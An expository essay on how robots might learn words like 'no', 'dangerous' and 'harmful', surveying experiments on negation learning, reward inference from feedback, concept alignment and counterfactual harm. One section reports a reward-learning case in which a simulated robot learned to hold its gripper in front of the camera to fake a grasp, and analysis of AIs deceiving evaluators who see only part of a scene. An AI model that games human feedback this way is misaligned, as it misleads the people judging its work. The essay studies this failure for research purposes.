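Between sessions, the researchers turned the recordings into a vocabulary. They transcribed the speech by hand, because speech recognition made too many mistakes, and software gave every word a score for how strongly the speaker had stressed it:

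$$\text{stress}(w) = f_0(w) \times \text{energy}(w) \times \text{duration}(w)$$

Here $f_0$ is the word's highest pitch and energy is its peak loudness. The software put all three quantities on a common scale before multiplying them. It kept only the most stressed word of each utterance and stored it with the sensor and motivation data from that time. If someone stressed "no" in "no, you don't like that one" while the robot was frowning at the square, the new entry would combine "no" with the square, the turning away and a motivation value of −1.

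In the next session, the robot compared its current state with the stored entries about 30 times a second. Each time, it used the three most similar entries to choose a word, then raised that word's score and lowered all the others. When a word's score reached a threshold, the robot said the word and did not repeat it until its state changed or it had said something else.

The robot started with an empty vocabulary for each person, so it could only say words that this person had used. It also couldn't hear during a session, so its "no" depended only on its own state, even when it might look like an answer to "do you want the heart?" Because the disliked boxes changed from session to session, the robot could learn "no" while frowning at the square and later say it when someone offered it the heart.

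### Two sources for a child's "no"

The psychoanalyst René Spitz suggested in 1957 that children learn "no" from being forbidden things. A child reaches for something, the parent says "no", and the child cannot finish what it was doing. It becomes frustrated and connects the frustration with the word. Later it identifies with the parent and uses "no" to refuse things itself.

Roy Pea's observations of children suggest a simpler way to learn "no". Adults often put a child's reluctance into words, for example by saying "no, you don't like that" when the child turns away from a spoon. The child could then learn the word just by hearing it often enough while feeling unwilling. Both accounts could be true.

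The first experiment tested the second route, and the robot's frowns changed how people talked. In an earlier study, Saunders and colleagues used the same robot and nearly the same task, but the robot displayed no feelings, and "no" was the 50th most frequent word. In this experiment, "no" was among the ten most frequent words and ranked second among stressed words. About 61% of people's negative utterances described the robot's dislikes or asked about them. A coder who watched the recordings judged about 66% of the robot's negative utterances appropriate.

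Förster, Saunders and colleagues tested Spitz's idea in *Robots Learning to Say "No"* (2019) by repeating the experiment with ten people and adding forbidden boxes to the first three sessions. Coloured dots on the side facing the person marked two or three of the five boxes as forbidden, and the person had to push the robot's arm back if it tried to touch one. When the arm met resistance, the robot's motivation value became negative and it frowned. The last two sessions had no forbidden boxes, so that the researchers could compare the two groups of robots (physically one robot, with a separate vocabulary for each teacher).

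Prohibitions looked like very good teaching material. Every one of them contained a negation word, and in 61% of them it was the most stressed word, compared with 38% for descriptions of the robot's dislikes. Förster and colleagues therefore expected the robot to use "no" better than before. It did much worse. The table shows how many of its negative utterances in the last two sessions were appropriate, averaged over the teachers:

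| Teachers included | Without forbidden boxes | With forbidden boxes |
|---|---|---|
| All whose robot used a negation word | 74% | 33% |
| Only those whose robot did so at least ten times | 64% | 28% |

The difference was statistically significant in both comparisons. The percentages are rough, because a second coder who rechecked about a fifth of the utterances often disagreed with the first (kappa was below 0.5). But neither coder was consistently more generous, and their disagreement alone seems unlikely to have produced such a large gap.

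### Why the robot learned the wrong thing

The trouble was mostly in the timing. The system connects a word with the robot's state at the moment when the person speaks, so "no" has to coincide with a negative state. The share of utterances for which this was true varied a lot:

| What the person said | Without forbidden boxes | With forbidden boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions, such as "you don't like it" | 66% | 63% |
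| Questions, such as "don't you like it?" | 40% | 58% |
| Prohibitions, such as "you can't touch that" | none occurred | 18% |

People said only 18% of their prohibitions while holding the robot's arm, and 12% before taking hold of it. They said 46% without restraining the robot at all, although the researchers had shown them how to do so. Many moved the box out of reach instead.

The robot's motivation value depended on the box and on pressure against its arm. It had no goal of getting the box, so it wasn't annoyed when a person said "no" and took the box away, as a toddler probably would be. If the robot was smiling and reaching for the box when this happened, it stored "no" with a positive value. In a later session it might smile, hold out its hand for a box it liked and say "no".

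The result casts doubt on Hebbian learning, which only connects things that happen at the same time. Extending the time window to include the few seconds after each utterance might help with the 12% of prohibitions that came just before the restraint, but it would not help with the 46%, because those cases involved no frustration.

Förster and colleagues think that reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns how well its actions serve a goal, would work better. The robot could then become frustrated whenever someone kept it from reaching an object within a certain time. Association might still be enough if the tone of a prohibition upset the learner directly, because the "no" would then cause the negative state it had to be paired with, without anyone having to hold the child's arm.

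The experiment doesn't refute Spitz, though. Nobody had measured how closely prohibitions coincide with frustration in real families, and people may be more reluctant to grab a robot's arm than a toddler's. In home videos, Förster and colleagues found some parents who only said "no" and others who then physically restrained the child, but a handful of videos can't show which is typical. There were also no figures on how often toddlers use "no" inappropriately, so even the first robot's 66% is hard to judge.

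The timing of the robot's speech also affected how people understood it. The robot spoke once a word's score had risen far enough, which could be well after the person had finished talking. When that happened, the coders often couldn't tell whether "no" meant "I don't want that" or "that isn't a heart".

### Emotion and abstract words in people

Förster and colleagues suggest that the same mechanism could teach words such as "sad", "happy" and "like", and perhaps other abstract words. Some psychologists propose that children learn in a similar way, an idea known as affective embodiment. Reggin, Muraki and Pexman (2021), in *Development of Abstract Word Knowledge*, give the example of a child who first connects "love" with the feeling of being cuddled.

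Part of the evidence comes from how fast adults recognise words. They usually recognise concrete words faster than abstract ones. In older theories, this is because concrete words call up images or have stronger links to familiar contexts. In *The representation of abstract words*, Kousta, Vigliocco and colleagues (2011) compared 40 abstract and 40 concrete words that were equally easy to picture and to place in a context. People recognised these abstract words slightly faster, in 568 milliseconds on average against 590. Kousta and colleagues attribute this to emotion, since abstract words tend to be more positive or negative than concrete ones.

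This concerns adults who already know the words. Ponari, Norbury and Vigliocco (2018) studied learning in *Acquisition of abstract concepts is influenced by emotional valence*. They compared ratings of 13,266 English words and found that adults estimated that they had learned both positive and negative abstract words earlier than neutral ones. But when the researchers tested whether children aged 6 to 11 recognised spoken words, emotion affected recognition of abstract words only among 8- and 9-year-olds, and only for positive words.

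The lack of an effect for negative words matters here because "harmful" and "dangerous" are negative. The effect could be missing because of how adults talk to children. In a collection of adults' speech to children, more than half of the 50 most frequent words with emotional ratings were positive, and none were negative.

It is also unclear whether the learner has to feel anything when it hears the word. In *The role of emotional valence in learning novel abstract concepts* (2020), Ponari and colleagues taught unfamiliar abstract words to children aged 7 to 10. Up to the age of 8 or 9, the children learned emotional words better than neutral ones. But lessons that emphasised emotion worked no better than those that gave factual information. The advantage seemed to come from the word's meaning rather than the child's mood when learning it.

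Dong, Mak and colleagues (2025), in *How do children learn new words via reading emotional narratives?*, point out that the factual lessons also contained many emotional words. In their own experiment, 118 children aged 7 to 11 read very short stories with invented adjectives, such as one about a "lenful argument" with a classmate. They later recognised about 74% of the words from happy or unhappy stories, compared with 67% from neutral ones. When they could see the story, they also suggested suitably pleasant or unpleasant meanings. When they saw the word alone and had to say whether it was positive, negative or neutral, they were right 37% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. So they still relied mostly on the story for the word's emotional meaning.

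Adults who read similar stories in *Learning new words via reading* (2025) also gave the new words meanings that matched the mood of the text. Participants in these experiments did not live through emotional events, such as having an argument or winning a prize, while learning the words. The stories may have stirred some feeling, but Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the readers could also have relied on the surrounding words. Lenci, Lebani and Passaro (2018), in *The Emotions of Abstract Words*, argue that experience of language is not enough by itself to make a concept embodied. Brain studies are consistent with both emotion and language contributing to meaning. According to *The experiential basis of concepts* (2026), a review of nearly 120 imaging studies concluded that abstract meanings depend more on linguistic, emotional and social associations than concrete ones do.

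Emotion therefore seems to help with learning some abstract words at some ages. The evidence doesn't show that feelings are necessary for learning these words, or that a feeling alone is enough to learn what a word means.

### From "no" to "bad" and "harmful"

If the people in the first experiment had said "bad" instead of "no" whenever the robot frowned, the robot would have learned "bad" just as well. It would have said it about the square in one session and the heart in the next, depending on the table of values. Nothing was wrong with the boxes, so the word would have expressed only the robot's aversion.

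Tying a word to the robot's own motivational state is acceptable for "no", because a refusal is supposed to express what the speaker wants. But whether something is harmful does not depend on what the speaker wants. A person can enjoy cigarettes and call them harmful, or hate the taste of a medicine and call it good for you. A knife would be just as dangerous to a baby if the robot's motivation value for it were zero.

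The prohibition experiment contains a small version of this problem. In each of the three sessions with forbidden boxes, the robot liked at least one forbidden box and disliked at least one allowed box, so it could not infer from its own likes which boxes were forbidden. It could not see the dots either, because they faced the person. It could find out only when somebody pushed its arm away, which did not happen for nearly half of the prohibitions.

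A single number is also too coarse to distinguish many evaluative words. Förster and colleagues found that the robot used only a fraction of the words it had stored. They suspect that when several words share the same state, the most frequent one keeps the others from being used. For example, "bad", "harmful", "sad" and "no" could all be linked to a frown and a value of −1, and the robot would then mostly say whichever word its teacher used most.

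To learn "harmful to the baby", the robot would need a separate estimate of how well the baby is doing and would have to connect the phrase to it. Förster and colleagues state that their system has no concept of self or other. The robot would need both concepts and a way to infer another person's state from crying, flinching or what people say. It would also have to look ahead, since a baby may be happy holding a knife until the knife cuts it. Distress is also an unreliable sign of harm, because a child may scream while a parent removes a splinter.

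A designer could give the robot a kind of sympathy, so that its motivation value fell whenever it detected that someone was in pain. "Bad" would then be connected to something that matters to people. But the designer would have decided in advance what the robot should be averse to, and the teacher would only supply a name for it.

If tone can upset a learner directly, an alarmed voice could lower the robot's motivation value, and the robot would then associate "dangerous" with situations that alarm the teacher. This is closer to the word's meaning than the robot's arbitrary dislike of a box. The robot would still miss a warning that the teacher gave calmly, and it might learn that football on television is dangerous if the teacher sounded alarmed while watching it. To avoid such mistakes, it would have to work out what the teacher was alarmed about.

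## Reading evaluative language as evidence of what the teacher values

To find out what a teacher is alarmed about, a robot can treat a remark such as "that isn't safe" as evidence about the teacher. The classifiers described earlier look for a property of the scene that matches the word. The alternative is to look for the teacher's reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome or action according to how much the teacher wants it. It is usually a weighted sum:

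$$R(s,a) = \sum_i \theta_i\,\phi_i(s,a)$$

Here $s$ is the situation, $a$ is the action, and each $\phi_i$ is a feature, such as whether a pan handle sticks out over the edge of the stove. The weight $\theta_i$ is positive if the teacher likes that feature and negative if the teacher dislikes it.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers such weights from people's actions, and researchers have extended the idea to what people say. "Careful", "not like that" and "you should have turned the handle" share no words, but they are all evidence about the same weights. The robot can learn from all of them without a separate classifier for each word, then use the weights to choose between actions.

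### From sentiment to preferences

In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) built learners of this kind for a computer game. One player steers a robot to collect coloured shapes within eight seconds. The other player, the teacher, sees how many points each shape is worth and sends chat messages after each round. In one version, pink shapes earn points and squares count for more than triangles, so a pink square is worth a lot and a pink triangle only a little.

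The researchers first had 104 pairs of people play ten rounds each. The teachers' feedback took three forms:

- Evaluations, such as "Not a good move", concern what the learner just did. The relevant features are those of the objects it collected.
- Instructions after the fact, such as "Top left would have been better", concern something the learner could have done. The relevant features are those of the objects in that corner.
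- Descriptions, such as "I think Yellow is bad", name the features directly.

Evaluations occurred in 63% of rounds, descriptions in 34% and instructions in 6%. Teachers tended to describe at first and to evaluate once the learner had improved.

The artificial learner runs each message through a program that scores its sentiment, and multiplies the score by 30 to get a number $\zeta$ between −30 and 30. It then works out which form of feedback the message is and lists the relevant features in a vector $f$, scaled so that the entries add up to 1. Finally, it assumes that

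$$\zeta \sim \mathcal{N}(f \cdot \theta,\ \sigma^2)$$

which means that the sentiment should equal the average weight of the relevant features, apart from some random noise. Finding the weights that best explain the messages is then an ordinary regression problem.

To illustrate the calculation, suppose a kitchen robot tracks only two features, "pan on the stove" and "handle over the edge". As in the game, its estimate of each weight starts at 0 with a variance of 25, and the noise has a variance of 0.5. The robot puts a pan on the stove with the handle over the edge. The teacher says "that isn't safe", which we assume scores −5, and then adds "a pan on the stove is fine", which scores 2.

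| After hearing | Pan on the stove | Handle over the edge |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0 |
| "that isn't safe" | −4.8 | −4.8 |
| "a pan on the stove is fine" | 1.7 | −10.9 |

The first remark is about everything the robot did, so it counts equally against both features. The second remark rules out the pan as the problem, so nearly all of the earlier complaint then counts against the handle.

However, the calculation represented the word "safe" only as a score of −5, which is as coarse as the single motivation value of the robot that learned "no". The robot would have learned the same weights from "That's ugly" with the same score, so it could not tell a parent whether the kitchen was safe for the baby.

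Sumers and colleagues compared three learners. The literal learner works as described above. The pragmatic learner adds two assumptions about how people talk. It treats a message with no detectable sentiment, such as "pink circles", as praise, and after each message it lowers the weights of all the features the message left out. The third learner is a small neural network trained on rounds from the human games. It predicts the weights directly from the words and the objects collected, without a separate sentiment score.

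The researchers recruited another 148 people to teach these learners. They also tested what each learner could gain from the descriptions in the original games alone. The scores are percentages of the highest possible score:

| Learner | With live teachers | From descriptions alone |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 34.7 | 40.6 |
| Neural network | 35.0 | 53.2 |
| Pragmatic | 42.8 | 58.2 |
| Human | 44.3 | not tested |

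The pragmatic learner did almost as well as the human learners, who could also see their own scores. But its assumptions suit a game in which teachers mostly point out what is worth collecting. In a kitchen, it would count a shout of "the knife!" as praise unless the sentiment program found the words negative. The neural network handled negative descriptions badly because they were rare in its training data, so it might misread "knives are dangerous."

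### When to describe and when to instruct

A general statement covers more cases than a correction, but people also teach by giving instructions. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) explains why, using the example of a guide who helps a tourist pick mushrooms. The guide can say which mushroom to take from the patch in front of them, or describe what makes a mushroom good or bad.

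The better choice depends on how many decisions the listener will make with the advice, a number they call the horizon, $H$. The value of an utterance $u$ is

$$U(u) = \frac{1}{H}\,U_{\text{present}}(u) + \left(1-\frac{1}{H}\right)U_{\text{future}}(u)$$

where $U_{\text{present}}$ is the reward the listener can expect from the current decision and $U_{\text{future}}$ is the average reward from later ones.

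Suppose, with invented numbers, that "turn that handle inwards" is worth 1 now and 0.1 in each later situation, while "things that stick out over the edge are dangerous" is worth 0.8 now and 0.6 in each later one. If the robot makes only this decision, the instruction is better (1 against 0.8). If it makes four decisions, the description is better, with an average of 0.65 per decision against about 0.33. A robot that works unsupervised therefore needs descriptions more than a robot whose owner stands beside it does.

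In an online experiment, 99 participants each advised 28 tourists by choosing from menus of instructions and descriptions. As the model predicted, they mostly gave instructions when the tourist would visit only one patch and descriptions when the tourist would go on to visit more.

The choice itself therefore gives the listener some information. A guide who says "take the spotted red one" is probably thinking only of this patch, so the listener should not conclude much about mushrooms in general. Sumers and colleagues built a listener that infers the guide's horizon and reward function together. In later patches, its choices earned an average reward of 0.94, compared with 0.79 for a listener that took every utterance literally. Two listeners that each assumed the same horizon for every guide earned 0.83 and 0.91. Most of the improvement came from instructions, from which a literal listener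 learns nothing about other mushrooms.

The listener already knew what "spotted" and "blue" meant, and the descriptions gave exact values, such as +1 for spotted, whereas "dangerous" comes without a number. The model predicted that guides would exaggerate, because an overstated value makes the listener more likely to choose the right mushroom, but participants usually preferred the true value. Parents warning a toddler may exaggerate more, and a robot that learned from such warnings would overestimate many small risks unless it allowed for the exaggeration.

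### Words together with a push

"Stay away!" is as vague as "that's dangerous!", but people often act while they say it. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that learns from both the words and the action. It uses the example of a driver who nudges the steering wheel as a partly automated car approaches a traffic cone. The nudge moves the car away from the cone, but may also move it out of its lane and closer to a puddle. From the movement alone, the system might infer that the driver prefers to be near puddles.

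A language model reads the driver's remark along with a description of the nudge and the scene. It estimates which features the remark concerns, how their weights should change, and how specific the remark is. The system then updates each weight:

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i + \frac{v_i}{\Lambda_i v_i + 1}\,\Delta\Phi_i + \frac{1}{\Lambda_i v_i + 1}\,\mu_i$$

Here $\Delta\Phi_i$ is how much the nudge changed feature $i$, and $\mu_i$ is the change the words suggest in that feature's weight. The variance $v_i$ is larger for vaguer remarks, and $\Lambda_i$ is large for features the remark does not concern, which keeps their weights almost fixed.

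Suppose $\Lambda_i$ is 1. For a specific remark such as "stay away from the cones", $v_i$ might be 0.1, and the update multiplies the driver's nudge by 0.09 and the suggestion from the words by 0.91. For "stay away!", $v_i$ might be 9. The factors are then 0.9 for the nudge and 0.1 for the words, so the system relies mostly on the nudge.

With simulated drivers on a road with a cone and a puddle, the average error in the weights was 0.08 when the system learned from both steering and words, compared with 0.59 when it learned from steering alone. In a study with 15 non-experts, combining the two was also significantly more accurate than using either alone. These drivers often said things like "move to the right lane", which doesn't correspond directly to any feature the system tracked.

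A household robot could use the same method when a parent says "that's dangerous" and turns the pan handle inwards. The action would show which feature the parent objected to, and the words would show that the parent was not just tidying up. Other recent systems use language similarly. In *Masked IRL* (2025), a language model marks which features matter before the robot learns from demonstrations.

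### When teacher and robot see the situation differently

Reward inference can go wrong when the teacher and the robot understand the situation differently. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) imagine Alice, who wants coffee. She prefers a bakery in a courtyard, but the only way in is through a building she doesn't realise is unlocked, so she goes to a fast-food restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows it is unlocked will conclude she prefers fast food.

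Their solution is to infer Alice's idea of the world along with her preferences. If $\tau$ is the path she takes, $R$ her reward function and $\tilde{T}$ her own understanding of what leads to what, the observer calculates

$$P(R, \tilde{T} \mid \tau) \propto P(\tau \mid R, \tilde{T})\,P(R, \tilde{T})$$

whereas standard methods assume that $\tilde{T}$ is the same as the true $T$. The researchers also derive a limit on how much this assumption can cost the learner:

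$$\text{loss} \le \frac{\gamma\,|R|^{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\max_{s,a}\,\lVert T(\cdot \mid s,a) - \tilde{T}(\cdot \mid s,a)\rVert_1$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. Raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$ from 90 to 9,900, so a small misunderstanding can matter far more when the learner plans a long way ahead.

Rane and colleagues tested the idea in simple mazes with a pink goal, a yellow goal and some shortcuts. In the hardest case, a simulated walker preferred the pink goal but didn't notice the shortcuts, so it reached that goal in only one maze out of three. The standard method inferred with high confidence that the walker preferred yellow. The method that also inferred what the walker had noticed got the answer right, as did 70% of 100 human participants. In the other three cases, at least 98% of participants were right.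 The test was easier for the new method because the researchers had specified in advance that walkers might overlook shortcuts. A robot in a home would have to consider far more things that people might not know.

A grandparent might leave dishwasher tablets within a toddler's reach because they don't know how harmful the tablets are. A robot that assumed the grandparent knew would conclude that they didn't mind the risk. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, argue more generally that an AI system must share people's concepts before anyone can align its values with theirs.

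The robot may also be the one that lacks the concept. If the robot in the earlier example had no feature for handles over edges, "that isn't safe" would count entirely against the pan on the stove. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents a system called FLEX that uses corrections to repair the list of features. Suppose a robot carries coffee over a computer and the user says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model makes up to three changes:

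1. It adds a feature for the distance to the laptop, and writes the code that calculates it.
2. It generalises the feature to all electronic devices, since the user would presumably not want coffee on a phone either.
3. It removes features that now seem irrelevant, such as the distance to a wooden bowl.

The robot then learns the weights from demonstrations. In seven simulated navigation tests, FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1, where 1 is the best possible behaviour. A method that could only add features scored as low as 0.59. Twelve people who typed corrections to a simulated robot arm thought FLEX understood their intentions better than two simpler methods did, although the researchers had told them which preferences to teach.

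FLEX therefore partly solves the problem of missing concepts. It works when the language model can infer what the user has in mind, but the researchers acknowledge that it fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences. It also ignores how strong a preference is, so "Stay even further away from the laptop" adds nothing if the robot already tracks that distance.

### Which actions count as similar

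A robot that has the right features may still group situations differently from its teacher. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024) studied how much this matters in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*. They wrote short descriptions of 50 actions, such as "Pick up illegal items at the post office", and had 20 people rate each action from 0 to 100 for morality, fairness, honesty, integrity, loyalty, compassion, popularity, social status, enjoyability and difficulty. People also judged how similar the actions were.

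The artificial agents had to choose actions with high ratings. An agent repeatedly picked one of ten actions, received a reward close to its human rating, and estimated the value of other actions from their similarity to those it had tried. In the simplest case, with two known actions that are equally similar to a new one, the estimate is

$$\hat{y} = \frac{c\,(y_1 + y_2)}{1 + c_{12}}$$

where $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the known values, $c$ is the similarity of each to the new action, and $c_{12}$ is their similarity to each other.

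Suppose, again with invented numbers, that stealing sweets has a value of −40 and shoplifting has a value of −60, with a similarity of 0.6 between them. An agent that assigns a similarity of 0.8 between taking someone's coat and each of these thefts predicts a value of −50 for taking the coat, while an agent that assigns a similarity of only 0.2 predicts −12.5. The second agent would be much more likely to take the coat, even though both agents received the same feedback.

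The agents got their similarities from various language models, some of which matched human judgements more closely than others. After 1,000 choices among 25 of the actions, each agent chose among the other 25 without further feedback. Agents with more human-like similarities earned higher rewards on the new actions for nine of the ten scales. The correlations ranged from 0.23 for enjoyability to 0.63 for morality.

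Difficulty was the exception, with no significant benefit. Wynn and colleagues suspect this is because what counts as difficult depends on the person. The same could apply to "dangerous", since a kitchen knife is more dangerous to a toddler than to a cook.

Wynn and colleagues also conclude that human-like similarities make the learning period safer, but their results on this are mixed. For morality, agents with more human-like similarities took slightly more bad actions while they were still learning (a correlation of 0.14) and fewer in the second phase (−0.69). Compassion, integrity and loyalty showed the same pattern.

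An agent that used people's similarity judgements took about 38 immoral actions in 1,000 choices, while one that grouped actions by the length of their descriptions took 594. Grouping by length worked better when the task was to find the longest descriptions. Human-like similarities therefore seem to help because the ratings come from people, not because they suit every task. All the raters were English-speaking internet users in the United States, and none of the scales measured safety or harm.

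### What the teacher could see

Even a teacher who shares the robot's concepts can judge only what they see. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a method that the company developed with DeepMind. A person watches two short clips of an agent's behaviour and chooses the better one. The software fits a reward function to these choices, the agent practises to increase its reward, and the person compares more clips. A simulated figure learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices.

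The method went wrong when a simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object. The robot learned to hold its gripper between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp from the person's viewpoint. Training strengthened whatever behaviour people approved of, so the robot could learn to deceive them without being designed to. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture so that people could judge depth.

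Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse such cases mathematically. Suppose $G(s)$ is the true value of what happens in a clip $s$. The person sees only part of it, $o$, and has to guess the rest. Their choices therefore reflect

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid o)\,G(s')$$

where $B(s' \mid o)$ is the probability the person gives to each possible explanation $s'$ of what they saw.

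If a real grasp scores 1 and a fake one 0, and the picture makes the person 80% sure the grasp is real, a fake grasp scores 0.8. If the white lines lower that confidence to 5%, it scores 0.05. Lang and colleagues prove that standard training on such choices favours whatever maximises $G_{\text{obs}}$. When the resulting behaviour is worse than the best possible, the robot makes results look better than they are, wastes effort on making a good impression, or both. They assume that the same events always look the same to the person.

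A similar mistake could easily happen in a kitchen. Suppose a robot clears the knives off the counter and puts them in a low drawer that a toddler can open. A parent who sees the empty counter says "that's much safer", and the robot learns to do it again. Better sentiment analysis would not help, because the parent meant what they said.

The robot could show the parent where the knives went, much as the white lines showed depth. It could also take into account that the parent saw only the counter. Lang and colleagues show that a learner can sometimes recover a person's true values from their feedback if it knows how the person forms beliefs from what they see. In other cases, very different reward functions fit the feedback equally well.

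### Safety as a prediction of what people will say

In *Morphology dictates a robot's ability to ground crowd-proposed language*, Mahoor, Felag and Bongard (2017) include people's judgments in their definition of safety: a safe robot receives a command, considers an action and accurately predicts how people would judge it. A robot sent to fetch a book from behind a jammed door should predict that people would object if it broke the door down, but that they would approve if someone's life depended on medicine behind the door.

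To test a simple version of this, the researchers streamed simulated robots on the live video site Twitch for 31 days. Viewers proposed commands in the chat, and every three minutes the most popular proposal became the current command. One robot at a time moved for 30 seconds while viewers voted on whether it was obeying. The robots had ten body types, including a snake, a starfish and a four-legged table. The 550 participants proposed 516 different commands and cast 12,247 votes on obedience.

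Mahoor and colleagues then trained a neural network for each of eight body types to predict the votes from the robot's joint movements and head position. They used the commands "move" and "stop" and reversed the votes for "stop", so each network in effect predicted whether people would say the robot was moving. For seven of the eight body types, the predictions were significantly better than in a control test with shuffled votes. The starfish and the table had the lowest errors, so the researchers conclude that a robot's body affects how well it can learn what people mean. They do not know why, and the errors were still fairly high for all the robots.

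The experiment is therefore very different from the jammed door example. The networks also trained only on cases where all the votes agreed, although viewers sometimes disagreed in the chat. When one viewer complained that a robot was walking instead of running, for example, another replied "thats how i run".

A more recent system predicts judgements that are actually about safety. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, have a person watch a drone fly, usually in simulation, and stop any flight that becomes unsafe. The system stores the drone's state at each stop. On later flights, it warns when the drone comes within a certain distance of a stored state.

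To set that distance, the system measures how far each stored state is from its nearest neighbour among the others, and sorts the results from smallest to largest. With $N$ stored states and an acceptable miss rate of $\varepsilon$, it uses the distance at position

$$k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil$$

With 19 stops and a miss rate of 10%, this is the 18th smallest distance. Feldman and colleagues prove that the system will then, on average, warn on at least 90% of the flights the person would have stopped. This guarantee holds even with few examples, as long as the later flights are of the same kind as the earlier ones, but it does not limit the number of false alarms.

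The guarantee concerns what the person judges to be unsafe. If they never notice that the drone flies too close to a power line, the system can meet its target without warning about the line. This can be acceptable when safety is partly a matter of taste, such as how fast a drone may fly near someone, but it is a serious limitation when the person is wrong.

People can also feel unsafe near a robot that poses no danger. In *Robots in the City* (2026), one Korean participant said that a robot on a narrow road did not feel safe because it seemed to block the way, and another was uneasy about a humanoid because its purpose was unclear. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) treats perceived safety as a separate goal, which a robot can pursue by moving predictably and explaining what it is about to do.

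Evaluative judgments can also depend on who makes them. *Integrating Perceptions* (2025) studied robots in a medical evacuation scenario and found that bystanders felt safer than the people waiting for a robot to evacuate them. A robot trained on the bystanders' ratings would overestimate how safe it seemed to the people it was supposed to help.

Mahoor and colleagues acknowledge that predicting people's judgements is not sufficient for safety, since a robot could predict that people will object to it breaking down a door and do it anyway. They consider such prediction necessary, but this seems doubtful, because a lock that keeps a washing machine's door shut during the spin cycle makes the machine safer without predicting anyone's judgements.

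Verdicts are still useful evidence, because people know about many accidents that a robot has never seen. But verdicts can be mistaken, and people recognize this. If the parent later finds the toddler at the knife drawer, they will say that the drawer was never a safe place for the knives.

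## What "harmful" depends on beyond the visible scene

If a parent can be wrong about the drawer, then whether something is harmful must depend on more than what people say about it. Under the counterfactual comparative account, the most widely accepted among philosophers, an action harms someone if that person would have been better off overall had the action not happened. Suppose the robot moves the knives from the counter to the low drawer, and the toddler takes one and cuts a finger. The robot harmed the toddler by moving the knives if the finger would not have been cut had they stayed on the counter. A camera can record the drawer, the knife and the cut, but it can't record what would have happened if the robot had left the knives where they were.

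### Harm as a calculation

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this account into a formula. They use a structural causal model, which treats an outcome as the result of the action, the known circumstances and hidden factors, such as a patient's genes. If we knew the hidden factors, the model would give the exact outcome of every possible action. Since we usually don't, we infer from what happened which hidden factors are likely. We then run the model again with a different action and the same hidden factors.

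Let $a$ be the action, $x$ the circumstances, $y$ the outcome and $\bar a$ a default action to compare with. $U$ measures how good the result is for the person affected. The harm is

$$h(a,x,y) = \sum_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar a} = y^* \mid a,x,y)\,\max\{0,\ U(\bar a,x,y^*) - U(a,x,y)\}$$

where $y^*$ runs over the outcomes that the default action might have had. If the default would have turned out worse, the term is zero, so the good luck in one possible case cannot cancel the damage in another. Before acting, an agent can average over the outcomes it expects:

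$$E[h \mid a,x] = \sum_{y} P(y \mid a,x)\,h(a,x,y)$$

The formula for benefit is the same with the two utilities swapped. Expected benefit minus expected harm equals the gain in expected utility over the default. An agent that only maximises expected utility will therefore accept any amount of extra harm as long as it brings an equal benefit.

### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

Richens and colleagues illustrate the formula with a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom then die of the disease. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients recover.

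In one medical example, three independent hidden factors determine what happens to a patient. Half of patients are robust, meaning they would recover without treatment, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. Each treatment is compared with no treatment, and survival counts as 1 and death as 0. The expected harm of a treatment is then the probability that a patient dies after receiving it but would have lived without it.

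The patients who die after treatment 1 are resistant and not robust, so none of them would have survived untreated, and the harm is 0. The patients who die after treatment 2 are the allergic ones. Half of them are robust and would have survived untreated, so the harm is $0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.1$.

| Out of 100 patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recover | 80 | 80 |
| Die, but would have recovered untreated | 0 | 10 |
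| Recover, but would have died untreated | 30 | 40 |

Given only the outcomes, a classifier receives 80 recoveries and 20 deaths for each treatment, so it cannot tell which is more harmful. Even a perfect clinical trial would not confirm the figure of 0.1, because no patient can both receive treatment 2 and go untreated. The trial would show only the death rates with each treatment and with none, and these would be the same whether treatment 2 harmed nobody or 20% of patients. It would harm nobody if the disease would have killed all the allergic patients anyway, and 20% if they would all have survived untreated.

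### Why scoring outcomes is not enough

A designer, or doctors giving feedback, could give deaths after treatment 2 a worse score. That would work as long as treatment 2 remained the more harmful one. Richens and colleagues prove that no such score works in general. Their theorem covers what they call factual objectives, which score an action by the average of some function $J(a,x,y)$ of the action, the circumstances and the actual outcome. The reward functions that robots infer from a teacher's remarks are usually factual objectives.

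The theorem assumes at least two actions besides the default. For any two of these three actions, the best outcome of one must be better for the person than the worst outcome of the other, so that the outcome doesn't depend on the action alone. The theorem also assumes that no hidden factor influences both the choice of action and the outcome. Under these conditions, for every factual objective, there is some change in how outcomes depend on actions after which maximising the objective causes needless harm, even with retraining. Harm is "needless" if another action would have been at least as good for the person on average and less harmful.

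A simplified version of the proof uses two drugs, A and B. With either drug 80% of patients recover, and without treatment 50% do. In one possible world, drug A kills only patients who would have recovered without it, so its harm is 0.2. In another, the patients who die after taking A would all have died anyway, so its harm is 0. The harm of drug B is 0.1 in both worlds. Because the recovery rates are identical, a factual objective has to rank the drugs the same way in both worlds. Choosing A causes needless harm in the first world, and choosing B does so in the second.

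The theorem doesn't show how likely such a change is. The proof also has the system choose between two actions other than the default. An objective that always favoured the default would therefore avoid the problem, but a robot with that objective would only ever take the default action.

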